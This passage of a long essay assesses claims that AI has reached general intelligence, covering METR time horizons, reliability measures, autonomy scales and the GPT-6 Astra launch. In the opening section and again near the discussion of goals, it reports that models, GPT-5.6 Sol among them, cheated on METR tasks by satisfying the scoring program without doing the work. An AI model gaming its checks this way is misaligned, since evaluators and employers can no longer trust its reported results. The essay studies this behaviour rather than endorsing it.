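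Counting cheating as failure suits an employer best, because the employer did not get the work, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Dropping the runs with cheating can overstate the model's ability, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot do, and dropping those runs removes its failures. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy a scoring program. Anyone who quotes a horizon of several days for a model should say which rule was used.

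The human times are also less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can appear short if one person solved it quickly. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of the length of any one horizon.

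### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. Agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes. Take a task with 20 steps, each of which the agent gets right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

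$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. To finish 80% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of human working time, in the way that a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. The chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of length $h$, the 50% horizon:

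$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's old task set. The statistical model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Participants in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, an online discussion of the result, suspected that the measured value was somewhat low, but the alternatives they gave, 29 to about 40 minutes, are still less than half the prediction.

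One likely reason is that the half-life model treats every minute of work as equally risky, while real tasks of the same length differ a great deal. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on the half of its tasks that suit it and 20 minutes on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 73 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, or 0.19 times as long, even though each kind of task follows Ord's model exactly. The agent can fail even short tasks that don't suit it and complete even long ones that do. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, which looks like such a mixture.

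The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a long way.

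An invoice department would want a success rate of 99% or more, but there isn't enough data to measure time horizons reliably at that level. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a METR-style curve drawn through the model's 50% and 80% points gives about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even for a single kind of task, a tester needs roughly 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error.

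Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is the lack of such data. He argues that reliability has been the central problem with these systems, and that a graph based on only a 50% success rate does not address it. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike. Both can be right, because a 99% horizon may double every few months and still be too short for a payments team.

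### Reliability beyond the success rate

Two agents that each complete 80% of their cases may be very different to work with. One might always fail on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a fifth of its cases, while the other fails at random. A company can send the first agent's foreign invoices to a clerk, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, define the reliability of an AI system as how consistently it performs over time and under varying conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from safety engineering to break the idea into twelve measures under four headings. Applied to the invoice agent, the four ask the following:

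- **Consistency:** does it reach the same result when it processes the same invoice again?
- **Robustness:** does it still succeed if a colleague rewords the instructions or the accounts system is briefly unavailable?
- **Predictability:** when it reports that it is confident, is it usually right?
- **Safety:** when it fails, does it misspell a supplier's name or pay the wrong supplier?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models predate Astra, so the result does not describe the best current agents. But it shows that average success can rise without a matching rise in the reliability people need to leave an agent unsupervised. If a developer publishes only a success rate, buyers have to find out for themselves how reliable the agent is.

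Flehmig and colleagues attribute most failures in operation to environments that nobody could fully anticipate. They propose a monitor with two layers. The first flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a supplier's first invoice in a new currency. The second shows a person enough of the agent's workings to decide whether to step in. They present this design without measurements, and they assume that software can recognise an unfamiliar case, though failing to do so is one of the ways agents are unreliable.

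### Whether a long horizon shows general intelligence

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 16-hour horizon on them is weak evidence of how a system would do on 16-hour tasks in law or nursing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data for many of them. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Describing a model's horizon accurately therefore requires a separate figure for each domain.

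Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than a real job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR has acknowledged: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark shows. That conclusion is too strong, because Opus 4.6's time horizon is about two hundred times GPT-4's, and no plausible flaw in the tasks would create a gap that large. But the differences he lists explain why a long horizon on METR's tasks may not carry over to office work.

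OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the rate at which agents completed the company's real research tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents had not quite reached 50% on tasks of two to four hours, while the best models reached 50% on METR's updated tasks at a length of about a week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

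Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers choose which work to give agents, and they may choose harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, a forecast about office work should start from this kind of data where it exists.

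The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. The grading result is more informative because it includes a human comparison, and many competent people would also fail to design an evaluation that METR wanted. According to the article, the gap exists because developers can train models by trial and error where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much less easily where success is vague or slow to appear. If so, some of the growth in time horizons reflects practice at tasks with checkable answers.

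A long horizon is still evidence of abilities that matter for general intelligence. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A system that can do this for the equivalent of a week must be able to keep track of its work and revise its plans. Those abilities are useful in nearly every job, but tests outside software are needed to show whether a given model can use them there.

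### Whether unreliability rules it out

Unpredictable failures do not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people fail unpredictably too. METR's human testers, for example, failed at some tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an online analysis, compares Claude's success rates with the testers' and finds that Claude has basically caught up. This result depends heavily on how good the testers were, and METR has acknowledged that they had no strong incentive to succeed. If well-motivated professionals could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match people only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes.

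People are often better than agents at noticing a mistake before it does damage. If the agent in the 20-step task still makes a mistake on 5% of steps but catches and repairs half of its mistakes, only 2.5% of steps go wrong for good, and its chance of finishing rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs four in five, the chance rises to 82%, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so agents have been gaining this skill too.

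Ord noticed that the human testers' success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. The slow decline is only weak evidence for this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, and Opus 4.5's curve also shows it.

How much unreliability counts against a claim of AGI also depends on the definition. Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to a person's, so an agent that performs erratically doesn't meet it. Under DeepMind's ten faculties, making mistakes doesn't by itself count as a failure, but an agent that can't tell when it has made one is weak in metacognition, which is one of the ten. A tester can check for this weakness by putting a wrong exchange rate into the third step of a long reconciliation, giving the job to the agent and to several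 clerks, and recording who finds the error before the payment goes out.

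## Measuring autonomy and agency

An agent that notices its own mistakes needs less supervision, but people decide how much it gets. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code stops for the user's approval before every action (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). A user who turns on full auto-approval raises the agent's autonomy without changing what it can do, because the model and tools stay the same.

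*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does sums all day with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

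An agent's capabilities limit how much autonomy people can sensibly give it. Morris and colleagues hold that better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but don't determine which level people choose. An employer can let a poor agent pay invoices unsupervised, but the agent will probably make payment errors.

High autonomy also depends on recognising when to ask for help. On the scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level 2 can do well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an agent at level 3 can also decide to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2. They sent e-mails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, and removing an approval step would not give them that judgement.

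Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook uses "autonomy" differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes their view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. The invoice script that runs overnight is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition but hardly autonomous by Russell and Norvig's, because a programmer supplied every step. A company that calls its product autonomous may mean that nobody supervises it or that it learns for itself, and only the claim about learning has much to do with general intelligence.

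### Three scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Carmakers use a similar scale for self-driving vehicles, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it for agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The table shows their autonomy levels beside the two scales that describe how people and AI systems share the work.

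| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the agent does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (no such level) | Nothing |
| 1 | Tool: automates dull sub-tasks | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request | One task |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over |
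| 3 | Collaborator: an equal partner | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with human guidance | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | All tasks, in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can only watch or switch it off | All tasks, without oversight |

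A level number means little unless the speaker names the scale. "Consultant" describes the AI system in DeepMind's scale, by Morris and colleagues, but the user in Feng and colleagues' scale. "Collaborator" is level 3 on DeepMind's scale and level 2 on Feng and colleagues'. The more serious difference is at level 5, where Morris and colleagues expect the system to consult people when appropriate, while Feng and colleagues give the user no way to contribute. An agent that works alone for a week and then asks one well-judged question could be at level 5 on DeepMind's scale but would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues'.

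Morris and colleagues also thought that level 5 would probably require superintelligence or "Exceptional" AGI, their later name for the Virtuoso level. People already run agents without approving their actions, but few would place those agents at level 5. DeepMind's level 5 therefore makes sense only as a standard of trustworthiness, and an agent does not meet that standard just by running unsupervised.

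To show what the user's roles involve, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent has the same model and tools and receives the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. A consultant tells the agent which literature to explore further but can no longer take over its work directly. The agent contacts an approver when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format. An observer only receives the report.

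People do not always play the role a designer gives them. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything, which would make them observers in practice. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users did not correctly understand when they needed to take over from an agent.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot be used to determine an agent's level of autonomy because they measure whether it completes a task, not how much help it requests. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The assessor sets a required success rate and first runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short, a standby user begins to grant or refuse approvals, and in later rounds gives advice or shares the work, until the agent reaches the required rate. The least user involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level.

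Suppose an agent completes 70% of its cases alone, 84% with approvals and 93% with advice. It is at level 4 if the required rate is 80%, and at level 3 if the required rate is 90%. The assessor's threshold therefore matters as much here as it does for generality. An agent may also need its user either because the work is too hard or because its developer made it stop and wait, and the level doesn't distinguish between these causes. A log of what the user did can help to separate them. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea and report no results from it.

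### An invoice agent and a coding agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three dimensions to autonomy, each with levels from 0 to 5. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment. Goal complexity rises with an agent's ability to break a goal into parts and balance them against one another. Generality ranges from a single speciality to every human cognitive task.

The paper bases an agent's efficacy level on the size of its impact (minor, intermediate or comprehensive) and its environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). Minor impact in a simulation is level 1, and each step along either scale adds a level. An agent that can only observe is level 0.

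The first two rows of the table apply these levels to the invoice agent with a 500-euro payment limit and to a current coding agent whose user makes the important decisions. The other rows show Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own ratings.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
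| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The invoice agent scores 4 for autonomy because it handles standard cases alone and passes the rest to a person. An assessor who regards the larger payments as critical decisions could reasonably choose 3. The agent has one aim, which takes a sequence of steps, so it scores 2 for goal complexity. It also scores 2 for generality because its tasks are closely related, like those in driving a car.

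The invoice agent's efficacy is harder to rate because, although its impact is minor, the grid has no obvious place for a bank transfer. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environments, an agent affects the outside world only through people, and their physical environments contain tangible objects. A transfer can go through without a human intermediary or the movement of any object. They treated Claude's computer use as mainly mediated, and doing the same here gives the invoice agent a 2.

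The coding agent is at level 3 for autonomy because it does most of its work alone but depends on its user for critical decisions. Its changes to software last and can affect many people, so its efficacy is higher than the invoice agent's. It reaches level 4 for goal complexity because its tasks can involve goals that constrain one another. Adding a feature to a website, for example, might require it to change the database, keep existing pages working and satisfy the security rules. It can program, analyse data and write documentation, which puts it at level 3 for generality. Level 4 would require success across most domains of human cognitive work, and even the best agents fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

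The invoice agent has more autonomy, while the coding agent scores higher on everything else. Both could run on the same model. If the programmer turned on auto-approval, the coding agent's autonomy could immediately rise to 4, and access to the company's live systems could raise its efficacy too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile describes a particular deployment and changes with it.

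Neither profile shows whether a system is AGI. Autonomy and efficacy depend heavily on permissions, so a fully general system could score close to zero on both if its owner allowed it only to observe and answer questions. High scores don't show that a system is general either. The Waymo car equals or beats the coding agent on three of the four dimensions, but nobody considers it a general intelligence. Comparing their total scores (14 for the car and 13 for the agent) is meaningless because the levels only rank systems within a dimension.

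Generality is the most relevant dimension, but its level is an assessor's judgement, which still has to be supported by tests on unfamiliar tasks and real work. The level descriptions do not specify how well a system must perform compared with people, or how much practice it may have had. The levels are also too coarse to show recent progress. The current coding agent has the same profile as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far weaker model.

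The importance of the autonomy score depends on the definition of AGI, since OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy and *Levels of AGI* does not. Developers may have good reasons to keep even a general system's autonomy low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable except under tight restrictions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes it because people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous.

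### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's field study shows how people use this choice in practice. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and it timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. For agents that customers built on its models, the company could see only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting it by hand.

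The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling, so changes in who uses the product also affect it. A faster model also shortens turns without being any less autonomous.

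People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step and to intervene when something went wrong, so counting only approvals would have made it look as if they were giving up control.

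Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. This is some evidence that it can recognise uncertainty, though Anthropic concedes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its employees are unusually skilled users. Anthropic also contrasts the length of turns with METR's time horizon, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable.

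In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on minimally complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. These figures are percentages of calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes thousands of small edits affects them more than one that sends a single payment. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

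Claude also rated the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. Routine checks that computer systems were working (8.0) and automatic meeting reminders (7.6) were among the groups of calls with the highest average ratings. Ordinary software has done both for decades, so a high autonomy rating in real-world use is poor evidence of general intelligence.

### Agents that do AI research

AI companies also give agents the much harder work of developing AI. Anthropic uses its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude writes a "large majority" of the code it merges into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article on Anthropic's August risk report.

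That share measures how much code Claude produces but not how independently it works, since Claude could write the same code from a one-sentence request or under an engineer's line-by-line direction. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks come closer to measuring autonomy because they count only tasks that agents completed by themselves.

Anthropic's risk report also stated that AI makes the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga reports. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder adds that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps growing while people decide the direction of the work. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a person who only signs off on finished code is an approver, while one who also directs the agent along the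 way is closer to a consultant.

An agent can also work autonomously without doing research well. It might take a research question, write all the code and run every experiment alone, and then have its answer rejected by the specialists who posed the question. Anyone measuring how much of a research project an agent does alone should also have experts judge what it produces.

### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

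Computer scientists have long disagreed about whose goals an agent pursues. Franklin and Graesser (1997) define an autonomous agent as one that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) defines agents as acting to meet "their design objectives" (both cited in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel). The invoice agent clearly has design objectives, but whether it could have its own agenda depends on what goals are, which philosophers dispute.

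Wissuchek and Zschech summarise the standard theory, which holds that an agent acts because of mental states such as beliefs and desires. For example, a person reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. Harry Frankfurt and others emphasised the human ability to reflect on desires, as when someone asks why they eat under stress and resolves to stop. A defender of the standard theory would deny that the invoice agent wants to pay suppliers, unless some state inside the model functions as a desire does in a person.

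Other accounts leave out mental states. Floridi and Sanders (2004) require only that a system interact with its environment, adapt and operate without direct outside control. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) say that an agent must be distinct from its environment, initiate actions in it and be guided by goals. Wissuchek and Zschech drew on both accounts for their four conditions of agency.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational is a way to predict its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. This strategy, which he called the intentional stance, involves working out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will act accordingly. He distinguished it from the physical stance, which is prediction from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and the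 design stance, which is prediction from what a thing is built to do. Most people use the design stance to predict an alarm clock. A person playing a chess computer takes the intentional stance, expecting it to protect its queen, because nobody can trace its calculations during a game.

By this standard, even a thermostat could count as an agent, since one could describe it as wanting the room to be at 19 degrees. Dennett counted it as a minimal case, but describing it this way adds almost nothing because its single rule is enough to predict everything it does. The invoice script is similar. Describing a coding agent by its goals is much more useful. If its usual testing tool is missing, an observer who knows that its goal is working software can predict that it will look for another way to test the code. That prediction would be hard to make from the billions of numbers in the model.

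John Searle objected that a machine has only the goals and meanings that people lend to it. Dennett answered with a story about someone who wants to survive in cold storage until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, deal with other robots and make plans that its builder never foresaw. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are borrowed because they serve its builder's purpose, then human goals are borrowed too, because natural selection built people to protect their genes. Critics can reply that the two cases differ because only the robot's builder has purposes to lend.

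Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. The machine would be far too large to build, but it would behave exactly like an intelligent speaker without thinking. If Block is right, the way a system produces its behaviour also matters.

Two people can agree on everything an agent has done and still disagree about whether it has goals. Definitions of AGI based only on what a system can do, such as the one by Morris and colleagues, avoid this dispute. *Agents of Chaos* explains, citing Dennett, that words such as "believed" and "refused" refer only to an agent's observable behaviour and its own reports.

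The intentional stance is useful to assessors whether Dennett or the standard theory is right, because the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the one it was given. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, the goal of satisfying the scoring program predicted its actions better than the goal of doing the work. Dennett could say that satisfying the program was the model's goal in those runs, while a defender of the standard theory might call the cheating a habit left over from training. Assessors can look for this behaviour by setting tasks in which the assigned goal and an easier substitute lead to different actions, without deciding which explanation is correct.

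## Reaching a verdict: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of that weekend its president and the head of its main chip supplier had both said that AGI was here. Their claims differed, and OpenAI itself claimed less than either man.

### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI said

On launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that he expected people in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him more plainly: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra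 met their own definition and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman was vaguer about which model he meant in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. When a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

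Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with "400K GPUs coming online next". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang clearly did, because Nvidia supplied the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't make him wrong.

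OpenAI's launch page calls Astra the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world and lists its test scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. On the same Sunday as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution because no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning is about risk and doesn't depend on whether Astra is AGI.

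Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test for AGI. The Next Web writes that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it wrongly attributes to the company's charter. Even if he was, the phrase would not help much as a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the AI would have to be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it counts just as much against saying that Astra is not AGI.

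Neither man gave a definition, but a reader can still examine the general arguments about what would make such a system count as AGI. One is that breadth is enough. Another is that a collection of services could do all the work with no general system among them. A third is that systems like Astra still lack something essential.

### Whether breadth is enough

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with language. A chess engine and a language model both train on one task, but to predict the next word well in both a physics textbook and a detective story, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because people can then ask it to do an open-ended set of things. His 2023 essay with Peter Norvig was based on the fact that language models could already do things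 their makers had not directly trained them to do. In people, as Musser notes, language is a distinct faculty, and someone who loses speech to brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing that human-level intelligence is already here. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They hold that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

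The distinction is real because a system can take on an open-ended range of requests without succeeding at an equally wide range. A chatbot in 2023 would have produced a shift plan for a warehouse if asked, but the plan might have left the loading dock unstaffed for a day.

A defender of the breadth argument can reply that people also fail at most things. Few accountants could play the cello or plan the shifts well on a first attempt, which doesn't mean they lack general intelligence. The complaint about gaming benchmarks is also weaker against Astra than against earlier models, since ARC Prize built its games to be unfamiliar. Marcus conceded part of this on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model a genuine advance and was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had spent nearly a decade urging developers to try. His key question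 was how robust that ability is outside such games.

Breadth alone is enough for AGI if the required level of performance is low, as at the "Emerging" level of DeepMind's grid. By that standard, however, AGI existed by 2023 and did not arrive in September 2026, so breadth alone cannot support what Huang said. Anyone who thinks Astra made the difference must therefore consider performance as well as breadth, and specify the level of performance required.

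### Whether a set of services adds up to a general system

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioned whether advanced AI would be a single general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. One service develops new services, so the collection can expand to cover whatever people want done. In the invoice company, one service would match invoices to orders, another would fill in customs forms, and a third would plan the shifts. When the company needed a fourth, a development service would build it. Together they might do all the company's digital work without any single agent understanding the whole business or pursuing a lasting goal of its own.

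If the company then adds an agent that routes every request to the right service, it is harder to say whether that agent is a general system, because that depends on what happens when no service in the catalogue fits a request. Suppose a new law requires the firm to report the carbon emissions of its deliveries. An agent that can only choose from existing services would have to wait for an engineer, so the breadth would come from the catalogue and the people who extend it. If the agent could read the law, specify a new service, have it built, check its first reports and correct them, the agent and its services would together have learned a new job. On the whole-system view that Burnell and colleagues take, that combination would be general, even though the agent could not do any of the work by itself.

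Astra has done something like this on a small scale. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code while playing. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added others to handle the rules of combat, predict where patrols would move, and check its predictions against the screen. No engineer had supplied these programs. ARC Prize cautions that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such tools. The games also gave Astra quick, clear feedback, whereas the firm with the emissions report might not hear about a mistake until an auditor found it a year later.

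Brockman described a broader version of the same idea to Stratechery. Until recently, engineers had to write a connector before a model could use a piece of software. A model that can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse becomes "almost this universal connector", so any program people use could become one of its services. How much this adds depends on how reliably Astra uses those programs, and its score on computer workflows includes credit for jobs it left unfinished.

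The most serious problem with Drexler's picture is that information gets lost between services. For example, an invoice service reports that ten boxes never came, but the shift planner has no record that Thursday's overtime was for unpacking them, so four people turn up with nothing to do. In most offices somebody would have noticed, and noticing connections that nobody specified looks very much like general intelligence. Drexler's defenders can answer that coordination is also a task, which another service could handle. They might add that planes fly even though no employee understands the whole airline. But an airline's departments consist of people, each of whom is generally intelligent, so its success doesn't show that narrow parts could manage alone. Services are probably enough when someone has mapped the work's connections beforehand, but if the work changes in unforeseen ways, the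 collection would need a member that resembles the general agent it was supposed to replace.

### What Astra may lack

Other researchers accept that Astra is broad and capable but think it lacks something a general intelligence must have. They name efficiency, originality and learning from experience after training.

A clerk who handles invoices for a year gets faster and better at spotting the ones that look wrong, but a language model's network normally stays the same however many invoices it processes. The advisory firm Forrester writes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra can learn within one session but that "the learning dies with the run". Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and he considered the mechanism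 a detail. He said that letting a model write things down in a scratchpad has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect two years ago.

Notes can record facts, such as which supplier bills in Swiss francs, but they are worse at conveying skill, because much of what an experienced clerk knows is hard to put into words. Brockman said that during 2026 OpenAI's staff had carefully written instructions showing its models how the company does things, and that a number of them made Astra perform worse. He offered this as evidence that Astra generalises well enough not to need them. It also shows that written guidance goes out of date, so a system that learns by keeping notes must be able to tell when to ignore them. Testers could settle much of this by giving an agent and new employees the same kind of work for three months and comparing how much each improved.

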